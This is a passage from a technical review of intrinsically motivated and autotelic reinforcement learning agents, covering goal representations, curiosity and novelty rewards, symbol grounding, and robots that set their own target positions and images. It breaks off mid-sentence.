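# Grounding Goals and Concepts in Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Agents

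## Background: goals, rewards and concepts in agents without an assigned task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Usually an engineer sets the task by deciding what earns reward. Intrinsically motivated agents have no assigned task. They compute their own reward from novelty, surprise, learning or mastery, so exploring is itself rewarded. Some of them also set their own goals and practise until they can reach them. These are usually called autotelic agents, from the Greek for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), describes robots of this kind that have learned to walk, handle soft objects and use one tool on another.

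It is less clear what such an agent's goals mean. The agent typically stores a goal as motor settings, coordinates or a picture, from which a person could learn little about what the agent is doing or why. Researchers have tried to give these agents more meaningful goals using learned abstractions, relations between objects, words, programs and, more recently, language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In each case, it matters whether the goal works as a concept and where its meaning came from, since an agent can easily inherit that meaning from the people who built it.

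### One agent and its reward

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table. The arm's state at any moment is a list of numbers: the angles and speeds of its joints, and the position, rotation and speed of the box. An action is four more numbers, three for where the gripper should move next and one for the gap between its two fingers. After every action the simulator returns a new state and a reward. Here the reward is −1 as long as the box is away from its target and 0 once it lies there, within a fixed tolerance. The policy is the rule that turns a state into the next action, and learning consists in changing the policy so that the total reward goes up. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

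$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The reward alone defines the task, and it is only a number. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7, for example, means nothing by itself. Two reward functions with quite different numbers can rank every way of behaving in the same order, in which case they represent the same preference. On this account, reward is syntax, and its meaning is the preference over behaviour that it represents. Abel and Ho also restate an earlier theorem about the limits of this syntax: in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the latest state.

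In an ordinary project, the engineer decides what to reward, and specifying it can be laborious. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier robot that learned to stack one brick on another using a cost function with five fairly complicated terms that each needed careful weighting.

### Rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence

Psychologists call motivation "intrinsic" when someone does an activity because it is satisfying in itself. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) adapts the idea for robots and distinguishes "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who does maths homework in the hope of getting a dream job has an internal reason, but the motivation is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. It would be intrinsic if the child did the homework because they enjoyed the maths. Similarly, a robot's drive to keep its battery full would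 not count as intrinsic, even though the robot computes it internally.

They then sorted the possible reward formulas into families, of which two have mattered most. Knowledge-based rewards depend on the agent's predictions. Suppose the arm predicts where the box will be after the next push. A prediction-error reward pays it in proportion to its mistake:

$$r = C \cdot \lVert \text{predicted} - \text{observed} \rVert$$

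A novelty reward equals C · (1 − P(e)), where P(e) is the agent's estimate of the probability of event e. Both formulas draw the arm towards what it has not yet learned, but also towards anything that stays unpredictable, a flaw known as the noisy television problem. Neither formula contains a goal, so an arm rewarded for surprise may repeatedly knock the box off the table without ever trying to.

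Competence-based rewards need a goal. The agent picks one, tries to reach it, and computes its reward from how the attempt went. This can lead to very different behaviour from prediction-based rewards, because an agent can predict something without being able to control it. A robot might forecast exactly where a rolling ball will stop and still be unable to make it stop anywhere else. Oudeyer and Kaplan found competence-based rewards almost unexplored in 2008. Research on them has since grown into the field that Colas and colleagues survey, and recent work such as *Is this machine playing?* (2026) still uses the distinction between prediction and control to separate curiosity methods from autotelic ones.

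Oudeyer and Kaplan define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing information from different stimuli "independently of their semantics". The reward does not depend on what a sensor channel measures, whether colour, temperature or the angle of a joint. In their account, the interest of a self-set goal likewise depends on how the attempt goes, whatever the goal means. A later survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the clause about semantics. Excluding semantics was a sensible choice, since a robot that is supposed to be curious about anything cannot depend on knowing in advance what its sensors measure. But it also means that any meaning in the agent's goals has to come from something other than the motivation.

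### What a goal consists of

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is the goal-achievement function, which scores how well a state or a course of behaviour satisfies the goal. For the pushing arm, z is three coordinates and R tests whether the box is close enough to them. With the same arm and table, z could instead be a photograph, and R would measure how closely the camera's view resembles it. Or z could be the sentence "put the box beside the cup", and R would test whether the scene matches the sentence. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and z as input and outputs the next action, so one network can serve the whole goal space, meaning all the goals the agent can represent.

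In the pushing experiment, the researchers supplied both parts of the goal, and the computer drew the targets from a distribution they had chosen, so the arm was goal-conditioned but not autotelic. An autotelic agent contains both the scoring function and the mechanism for picking goals, according to *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022). This condition is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer can move a hand-written function from the "environment" box of a diagram to the "agent" box without changing the robot's behavior. Colas and colleagues accept that redrawing the diagram in this way can make an agent autotelic. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, selects at the start of each episode how much weight to put on curiosity and how much on the game's own rewards, and they count it as autotelic once the selecting mechanism is drawn inside the agent.

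It is more informative to ask what the agent has to learn. There are four candidates:

- how to represent goals, which means learning z;
- which goals are valid (a point inside the solid table top has coordinates, but no box can go there);
- which of the valid goals to pursue next;
- how to score achievement, which means learning R.

The survey calls any system that chooses among goals "autotelic", even if its designers supplied both the goal representation and the scoring function. This is the case for 12 of the 27 systems it classifies. Another 9 learn the representation but use a scoring function that someone else wrote. Only 6 learn both, and most of those learn within a space that the designers picked beforehand, such as camera images or positions on a floor plan.

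### Choosing goals and learning from misses

Learning progress is a common answer to the question of what to practise next. The agent records how far each attempt at a goal ended from the target, and compares older attempts with recent ones:

$$LP(g) = \text{mean miss in earlier attempts at } g \; - \; \text{mean miss in recent attempts at } g$$

Suppose the arm's average miss has dropped from 20 centimetres to 8 for a near corner of the table, but has stayed at 1 for the centre and at 40 for a spot out of reach. Learning progress is 12 centimetres for the corner and zero for the other two, so the arm keeps practising the corner. The knowledge-based version of learning progress uses the same subtraction with prediction errors instead of misses.

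Learning progress should compare prediction errors only within one kind of situation. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall. Its prediction error drops sharply, so a naive formula would give it a large reward even though it has learned nothing. They therefore group similar situations into regions and measure progress within each. Colas and colleagues note that later systems often use the absolute value of learning progress, so that the agent also practices goals it has begun to forget. An alternative is to prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, but this fails when success depends partly on luck, because the agent keeps returning to a goal it reaches half the time and will never reach more often. None of these measures depends on what the goal is, so pushing the box to an arbitrary corner outranks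 any useful goal the arm has already mastered.

Hindsight relabelling deals with a different difficulty. Early in training the arm almost never hits its target, so nearly every attempt returns −1 from beginning to end and there is nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right: the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further right. The agent therefore stores the attempt a second time, with the goal changed to whatever it in fact achieved:

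- As attempted: goal (30, 10), box ends at (45, 10), reward −1.
- As relabelled: goal (45, 10), box ends at (45, 10), reward 0.

Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not the physics, so the record of what happened stays true. It requires a learning algorithm that can use experience gathered under a different policy. In a toy problem, the agent had to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A standard learner could solve this for strings of up to 13 digits. With relabelling, it could solve it for 50 digits, a length with about a thousand trillion possible strings. The method is still in everyday use, and newer algorithms such as *GCHR* (2025) build on it.

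Relabelling depends on a function that takes a state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. For the arm, this function is one line of code that reads off the position of the box, and that line determines which of the many facts about the scene counts as the outcome. Nobody has such a line of code for a goal like "tidy the table". A function that could detect, in an arbitrary scene, that an attempt had accidentally made the table tidier would already contain most of the concept of tidiness.

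### Why a code can steer behaviour without being a concept

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. A computer that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but that meaning is, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Grounding is the missing connection between a symbol or internal code and the things, perceptions or actions it stands for.

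Unlike the dictionary reader, the arm has a code that connects with the world, since different coordinates make it put the box in a different place. Colas and colleagues even say that the scoring function and the policy give a goal its meaning, because the scoring function fixes what success looks like and the policy fixes what the agent must do to achieve it. That is correct as far as it goes, but a thermostat has about as much meaning of this kind. Harnad's example switches the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above. Its behaviour fits a rule, but no part of it represents that rule or could combine it with another. The numbers in a list of skills work similarly, as switches that a policy can learn to respond to very skilfully. If the numbers 3 and 17 were swapped everywhere in the agent, it would behave just as it did before.

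Harnad required more of a concept, and he described the requirements in layers. The lowest layer consists of copies of sensory input, which help a system tell two things apart but don't mean their objects any more than a camera's image does. Goals given as target photographs start at this level. The next layer consists of detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from mules and donkeys. A name attached to such a detector is grounded, but a set of names is still only "an inert taxonomy" until the system can combine them. It can then build "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", which is how someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one at first sight.

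In a footnote, Harnad limited the grounding problem to models of the mind. In his view, a machine that does its job does not need intrinsic meaning, though he suspected that robots would work better with it. This exemption is harder to apply to an autotelic agent, because nobody has assigned it a job.

His solution has critics. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that tying words to sensory representations connects one kind of representation to another and leaves open how either relates to the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and they doubt that grounded internal states would be enough for understanding. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) considers the problem ill-posed, and discusses a paper by the roboticist Luc Steels, who claims in its title that the problem has been solved. *Where Should Language Sit in a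 Multimodal Model?* (2026) traces more than thirty years of a related dispute about whether a system that learns from text alone has grounded words.

### Five tests

An autotelic agent has no assigned task, so there is no obvious measure of its performance. Experimenters can hold back some goals for a final evaluation, but Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the evaluation towards what the experimenters thought relevant. The five tests below are this report's own working criteria for conceptual understanding. Researchers dispute what understanding requires, and some would reject some of these criteria.

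1. Breadth: the goal covers many situations that differ on the surface. "Beside the cup" should hold for another cup, on another table, seen from another side. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) examines puzzle-solving programs in this spirit, with sets of varied problems that all turn on one concept, because a correct answer to a single problem is weak evidence of having grasped it.

2. Recombination: the goal combines with others to form new ones. The combining has to happen among goals, and blending the behaviours will not do. Abel and Ho give the case of a rat that knows one route past a blue cheese to a big one, and another route past a pink cheese to the same big one. Average the two routes and the rat may walk straight to the big cheese, missing both of the small ones.

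3. Extension: the agent can form or recognise the goal beyond its past experience, as with the first zebra. Most of the systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues can only pick goals that lie among outcomes they have already met.

4. Transfer: the goal survives a change of body or sensors. A person with an arm in plaster still knows what it is to pick up a cup. This is probably the most contestable of the five, since anyone who thinks that concepts are made of bodily experience will expect a new body to bring new concepts.

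5. Scoring: the agent scores the goal by what it means and not by a surface correlate. A scorer for "the block is in the drawer" might really respond to the block being out of sight, and then pay the agent for dropping it behind the desk. Strong systems raise the same doubt. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asks whether models that beat people at abstract puzzles do so through the intended concepts or through accidental regularities in the examples.

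The results for the pushing arm are mixed. Its goals have very little breadth, since each is a single position for one box. Two goals do not combine, since the point halfway between them is just a third position. There is some extension, because relabelling lets the agent learn to reach targets it never observed in training. The policies also worked on a physical robot after training only in simulation, but this was a mild test of transfer because the simulator modelled that same robot. The score matches the goal exactly because Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote the scorer to measure the position of the box, which is all the goal means. An agent can pass a test of meaning because its designers built that meaning in, so interpreting each result requires knowing who supplied the representation and who supplied the score.

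## Curiosity rewards that involve no goals

An agent can learn a good deal of skill without any goals. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from the screen image, without giving it the score. Its only reward was the size of its prediction errors. It learned to jump and to dodge and kill enemies, and it got through more than 30% of the first level.

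### Turning prediction errors into a reward

The obvious design would have the agent predict every pixel of the next image. Pathak and colleagues rejected it because of things like leaves moving in a breeze, which stay unpredictable but make no difference to the agent. They wanted predictions only about things that the agent can affect or that can affect it. Their design has four parts:

- An encoder, φ, compresses the latest screen images into 288 numbers, the features.
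- An inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and guesses which action it was. The encoder trains on this guessing task, so the features come to carry whatever helps to identify the action, and have no reason to carry anything else.
- A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features.
- The reward is the squared error of that prediction, scaled by a constant η:

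$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose there are only two features and η is 1. Mario lands on an enemy for the first time. The forward model predicted (0.2, 0.9), but the features of the new screen are (0.5, 0.5). The errors are 0.3 and 0.4, their squares add up to 0.25, and the reward is half of that, 0.125. After many such landings the model predicts (0.4, 0.5), and the reward for the same event is only 0.005. Because the forward model keeps learning, familiar events produce less and less reward, and the policy has to get its reward from other events.

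A curiosity-driven agent can learn to stay alive without a reward for survival. Dying sends it back to the start of the level, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns little curiosity reward there.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score and the signal that a game had ended, because the end signal can give away much of the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a network with fixed random weights. Beating random play is a weak test, and curiosity failed it in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. More impressively,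 an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of Mario in parallel discovered 11 levels, and two curious players of Pong kept up such long rallies that they broke the emulator. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) later outperformed the method of Pathak and colleagues on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

Burda and colleagues suggest that rewarding an agent for prediction errors leads it to score points because of how games are designed. Designers lay out a game so that progress keeps bringing new sights, and a reward for new sights therefore tends to lead the agent along the intended route. If that is right, some of the apparent purpose in the agent's play came from the designers.

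### The noisy television

Put a television showing random static in front of such an agent and the prediction error never goes away. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give an exact statement of the problem. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. For an ideal predictor:

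$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{information gained about the world} + \text{irreducible noise}$$

An agent that knows a coin is fair still gets one bit of surprise from each toss but learns nothing from it. The same happens in the test world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a grid in which half of the cells show 200 random black-or-white pixels, redrawn on every visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, so training can never reduce the error below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

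Pathak and colleagues expected their features to deal with this. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze with white noise, the agent still reached the goal every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But the noise in that test was unrelated to the agent's actions, so the encoder could ignore it.

Burda and colleagues then tested a harder case, a nine-room maze that gave a reward of 1 for reaching the furthest room. Agents with only this reward never found the room, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-model features, although some runs eventually reached the room consistently. The inverse model probably failed here because a new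 picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel, so training led the encoder to keep information about the picture, which was unpredictable.

### Why the agent has no goals

The Mario agent has neither a goal representation nor a goal-achievement function. Its policy, π(s), depends only on the current state and takes no desired outcome as input. The forward model does represent outcomes, since it predicts the next features, but the agent uses this prediction only to calculate the reward. The model predicts what will follow from an action the agent has already chosen, and the policy never receives that prediction.

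A curiosity-driven agent has a goal only in the sense that every reward-maximising program has one, including a program that plays chess for points. Its goal could be described as finding surprising things, but no particular state of the game stays surprising for long, because the forward model learns from each visit. The trained agent also has no input for specifying a goal, so nobody can ask it to go back and stand on a certain pipe. Hindsight relabelling cannot be applied either, because there was no intended outcome to replace with the actual one.

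A curiosity-driven agent without goals can get worse with further training. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Mario's first level and then ran it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. After they trained it further on the third level using only curiosity, the average fell to 97. The agent could not get past a certain point in the level, and once everything before that point had become predictable, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly degraded. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. An agent that kept a record of its goals and its competence at each could have detected the decline and gone back to practise.

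### Novelty in descriptions instead of pixels

Another way to handle the television problem is to change what counts as new. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A reward for new places sends it through every room of the house, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove. They propose also rewarding new descriptions.

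They tested this on 13 tasks from two families of games. In MiniGrid, the agent moves around a grid and must find a key to fetch a ball from a locked room. A program emits a short message whenever the agent does something noteworthy, such as opening a red door. Of the 652 possible messages, a given task requires only 6 to 12. MiniHack is based on the dungeon game NetHack and uses that game's own messages, many of which are useless ("That is a silly thing to zap").

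Their method, L-NovelD, keeps an existing bonus for new states and adds one for messages:

$$\text{bonus} = \max\big(N(\ell_t) - \alpha N(\ell_{t-1}),\ 0\big)$$

Here N(ℓ) is the novelty of message ℓ and α is a constant. The agent gets the bonus only the first time a message appears in an episode. Mu and colleagues estimated novelty with random network distillation, in which one network is trained to match the outputs of another whose random weights stay fixed. The trained network's error is larger for inputs that have rarely appeared, so it roughly indicates how rare a message has been. All agents also received the game's own reward for finishing the task, which was the measure of success. Across the tasks, L-NovelD scored 85% higher than the same method without messages. A fixed reward for every message failed because most messages are irrelevant.

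L-NovelD still has no goals, because the new bonus affects only the reward. Mu and colleagues also built L-AMIGo, which does use goals. A teacher network gives a student network a message as its goal, and the student earns a reward when that message appears. L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than its counterpart that uses map coordinates as goals.

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to realistic 3D scenes. In Playroom, a house full of toys and furniture, the agent had to lift, place or find objects on instruction. In City, it had no task and explored only for the intrinsic reward. A program with access to the simulator's internal state wrote captions of what the agent could see. Other versions replaced the captions with an image encoder pretrained on captioned photographs, so that two views counted as similar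 if people would describe them similarly. In both cases, the captions or encoder outputs were used only to compute the reward and were never given to the policy. Depending on the encoder, these agents needed 50–70% less experience than the baseline to learn lifting and placing, and 18–38% less to learn finding. In City, the agent with captions covered up to three times as much ground as the baseline, and the one with only the image encoder covered twice as much.

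### What the descriptions contribute

Descriptions could help in at least two ways. They sort situations into groups, and their wording shows how the groups are related, as with "red door" and "yellow door". Mu and colleagues tested these effects separately by replacing each message with an arbitrary number, which keeps the groups but removes the wording. This made no significant difference for L-NovelD, which uses messages only to measure novelty. L-AMIGo, which uses messages as goals, did significantly better with the real words, scoring 32% higher.

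Tam and colleagues ran roughly the opposite control. They kept the captions and their frequencies but reassigned them so that each caption covered a set of images that a random network represented similarly. An agent exploring with these shuffled captions learned to lift objects faster than one exploring by raw visual novelty, but it failed at placing and finding. Coarse groups evidently help somewhat by themselves, but the harder tasks also require sensible boundaries between them. Another control used an image encoder trained to name single objects, which helped with lifting and placing but hurt when the agent had to search cluttered rooms.

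In all these systems, people decided which situations share a description. They wrote the grammar behind MiniGrid's messages, the text in NetHack's code, the captioning program for Playroom and City, and the captions that the image encoders learned from. Tam and colleagues point out that a person would describe a screen of static as "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern, so an agent that explored using such captions would soon move on. That seems right, but it works because the person already knows that the patterns don't matter, which the curious agent had no way to find out. The resulting reward passes the test of breadth, since one description covers many scenes that look different, but the agent didn't learn to group those scenes itself.

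### Curiosity rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some newer work returns to learning progress, a remedy that needs no descriptions. Pathak and colleagues considered it in 2017 but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate the forward model's error before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On a screen of static the two are equal, so the reward is zero.

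One test used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings. An agent using the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues explored 91% of the possible states without the extra action and 13% with it. Hou and colleagues' agent explored 77% without it and 67% with it. Their agent was more robust to noise, but several older methods explored more when there was none. In a 3D maze, its advantage was modest. It visited 1,348 places on average across three noise conditions, 95 more than the runner-up.

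Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a measure of progress that takes less computation, using a sequence model that adapts to its input while its weights stay fixed. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions can match the true information gain in every environment. One of their rewards approaches the true gain over long trials if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist picks the next of several independent experiments. Some agents still use plain prediction error, such as the robot in *Learning to See through Action* (2026).

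The larger change is that researchers now use curiosity bonuses to train language models. The usual setting is a maths problem for which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. Models trained in this way tend to settle too early on a narrow range of solutions. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, therefore add a bonus for responses that the model itself considered unlikely:

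$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here q is the question, o is the response and T is its length in tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time. The bonus is about 0.11 if the model gave each token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave each token a probability of 0.5. Without a limit, the bonus would reward gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the reward for the answer. Unusual correct answers then gain the most, and confident wrong answers lose the most. Scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose by about 3 points.

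Choosing features is difficult here too. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often the model had produced similar responses, but the numerical summaries of whole solutions were so alike that most fell into the same few cells. *ExTra* (2026) nevertheless measures novelty by the distance between such summaries. *Count Counts* (2025) addresses something close to the noisy-television problem in text. A model solving a maths problem without tools may write stray computer code, which is new but irrelevant, so the designers manually exclude code from the bonus. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar responses instead, to stop a system from selecting answers that exploit flaws in its reward. These methods measure only unfamiliarity, so their designers must decide whether to reward or penalise it.

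In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling such bonuses curiosity. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions to improve them, and retain the improvement. A bonus for unlikely wording measures variety in the model's own output and involves no prediction about the world. The objection is fair to the formula above but weaker against a second bonus in *CDE*, which depends on how much several estimates of the coming reward disagree. That reward comes from outside the model.

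The Mario agent of 2017 seems to qualify as curious by this standard, since it met all four conditions in its small world. Amayuelas and colleagues add a fifth condition for open-ended settings: the agent must choose for itself what to investigate. They know of no system that fully meets all five. The closest they found is AutoDiscovery, which uses a language model to propose hypotheses and favours those whose tests most change the model's beliefs. It picks its own questions, but only about datasets people give it.

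## Robots that set themselves target positions and target images

Robotics researchers were letting exploring robots set their own goals several years before the curious Mario agent. They did so because many different movements have the same result, and a robot that varies its movements at random therefore spends most of its time on variations that make no difference. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) gives the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could be learning to push it in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer instead had the robot choose a result and then look for movements that produce it.

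### Searching among outcomes

One of their robots was a simulated four-legged walker with 12 joints. Each joint swings according to a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, so 24 numbers define a way of moving. Only three numbers define the outcome: the robot's final position on the floor (two coordinates) and the direction it faces. The robot explores as follows:

1. It picks a target outcome.
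2. It searches its memory for the past attempt that ended closest to the target.
3. It takes the motor parameters of that attempt and adds random noise to them.
4. It carries out the movement, and stores the parameters together with the actual outcome, whatever that was.
5. It updates its record of how fast it is improving in that part of the goal space, and picks the next target.

The noise in step 3 is larger when the best past attempt ended further from the target:

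$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{nearest}} + \lambda \cdot u \cdot D(\text{target},\ \text{nearest outcome})$$

Here θ is the list of motor parameters, λ is a constant, u is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, and D is distance. (The walker first tries to interpolate between several past attempts, and adds noise only if that fails to bring it closer.)

In an invented example, a robot arm with two motor parameters has to move a ball to position (0.3, 0.4) on a table. The closest past outcome is (0.25, 0.45), which came from the parameters (0.20, 0.70) and misses the target by 0.07. The arm adds noise to these parameters and tries (0.23, 0.66). The ball stops at (0.31, 0.41), which misses by 0.014, and the arm stores the attempt. If the ball had rolled to (0.6, 0.2) instead, the arm could reuse the stored parameters whenever that position became the target. This is the simplest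 form of hindsight relabelling, with a memory of past attempts in place of a neural network.

To choose targets, the robot divides the goal space into regions and keeps splitting them to separate areas of fast and slow progress. It takes about 70% of its targets from regions in proportion to their learning progress and 20% from anywhere in the space. For the remaining 10%, it picks a region by its progress and then a target near the one it has done worst on there.

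Baranes and Oudeyer let the walker pick targets from a space more than 25 times larger than the part it could reach. After 10,000 trials, robots that chose motor parameters at random had moved at most about 2.5 units sideways. Robots that chose targets by learning progress had moved up to 7.5 units sideways and covered almost twice the range forwards and backwards. In tests with a simulated arm, the method worked in goal spaces up to 100 times larger than the reachable area but did worse than random movement in still larger ones. A person still had to set rough bounds on the robot's targets.

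### An arm that discovers how to use a joystick

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of exploration to tool use. One experiment used a real robot torso with two joysticks in front of it. The right joystick drives a toy robot, which can knock a tennis ball around an arena. If the ball moves fast enough, a light comes on, and if it hits the edge, a sound plays. The torso moves its left arm using 20 motor parameters and receives the trajectories of 15 objects. Eight of these are distractors that it cannot affect, such as a button out of reach and two other toy robots that move at random.

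Each object has its own goal space. The robot first picks an object, usually one that it is getting better at controlling, and then a random trajectory for that object. Forestier and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing. They divided the possible positions of each object into a grid and counted the percentage of cells that the object had reached by the end of a run. These are the medians:

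| What the robot practised | Left joystick | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Goals for the ball only | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Goals for all objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals for a randomly chosen object | 18 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Goals for objects with high learning progress | 22 | 18 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Goals for objects in an order set by hand | 26 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

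A robot that only aimed to move the ball did no better than one that moved at random. It had no past attempt in which the ball moved, so it had nothing to improve on. Moving the ball required a chain of other discoveries. Random movements touched the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. Practising with the left joystick led the arm to the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right one moved the toy robot in 23%. Nobody had told the learning robot that joysticks are tools, and it started out treating them like any other object.

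Noise can easily ruin a movement that uses a tool, because a small change at the beginning makes the hand miss the tool. Forestier and colleagues therefore added noise only to the part of the movement after the target object had started to move. In a simulated setup with sticks, the arm moved the stick in 95% of the attempts aimed at it, compared with 7% when they added noise to the whole movement.

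The robot did not have to find the objects in its sensor data, because the researchers gave it a separate trajectory for each one. The failure of the robot with a single goal space for everything shows how much this helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) say plainly that the engineer provides the representation of the goal spaces. They also show that goals of this kind can be richer than target positions. A wheeled robot could score itself on a mixture of three things:

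$$R = \alpha\, e^{-\lVert d_g - d_1\rVert^2} + \beta\, d_2 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, e^{-d_3^2}$$

Here d₁ is how far and in which direction the ball moved, d_g is the movement the robot was aiming for, d₂ is its smallest distance from a wall, and d₃ is the energy it used. By choosing d_g, α and β, the robot can set itself the goal of moving the ball one metre to the left while saving energy. But it can only combine quantities that an engineer has already chosen to measure.

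### When the cup moves

Suppose the arm in this example has mastered the target (0.3, 0.4), where there happens to be a cup. Every successful attempt drops the ball into the cup, so an observer would naturally say that the arm has learned to put the ball in the cup. If someone then moves the cup to (0.7, 0.1), the arm still puts the ball at (0.3, 0.4), now on the bare table, and gives itself a perfect score.

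The arm could also learn to reach (0.7, 0.1) and every other position on the table. It could then put the ball in the cup wherever the cup was, provided that someone else looked at the cup and told it the coordinates. But it would still lack a goal that stays the same when the cup moves. No single ball position means "in the cup", because that depends on where the ball is relative to the cup. More practice would make the arm reach positions more accurately, but it wouldn't give the arm such a goal.

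### Learning the goal space from images

The next step is to let the robot learn its goal space from what it sees. Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated arm with seven joints in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*. Before the arm moved, the learner received 70-by-70-pixel images of a ball in various positions. An encoder learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code. The arm then explored much as described above, with latent codes as its targets.

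The most important type of encoder here is the variational autoencoder. It has two networks, an encoder that turns an image x into a code z and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the image from the code. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for an image, and KL measures how far it is from a standard bell curve. In the ordinary version β is 1. The second term is useful for setting goals, because an agent can draw a random code from the bell curve and usually get one that stands for a plausible image. The agent scores an attempt by encoding the final image and measuring its distance from the target code:

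$$R = -\lVert \phi(\text{final image}) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

With almost all the encoders that Péré and colleagues tried, the arm explored as well as it did with hand-made coordinates, and sometimes better. In a pair of example runs, an arm with a variational autoencoder found about 2,400 movements that moved the ball, compared with about 1,600 for an arm with hand-made coordinates.

This result is less surprising given that the researchers chose images that showed only the ball, without the arm, and differed only in the ball's position. An encoder that learned by itself to record what varied was therefore bound to record the position. The researchers had also spread the ball's positions evenly over a square, but the arm could reach only a disc inside it, so some of the sampled goals were impossible. Attempts at these goals pushed the ball towards the edge of the reachable area, which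 increased the variety of outcomes.

### Separating the ball that moves by itself

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, made the scene harder by adding a randomly drifting second ball that the arm could not grasp. How the code is organised matters in this scene. In a disentangled code, each number depends on one property of one object. If one number were instead the sum of the two balls' horizontal positions, an attempt to bring it to 0.5 could succeed or fail because of where the second ball had drifted, and the arm would learn little from the result.

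They encouraged disentangling by using a variational autoencoder with a larger β, which makes it more costly to put information into the code. They then grouped the numbers in the code into modules, ideally one for each ball. A goal specifies values for one module and ignores the rest of the code. The agent chooses module i with probability

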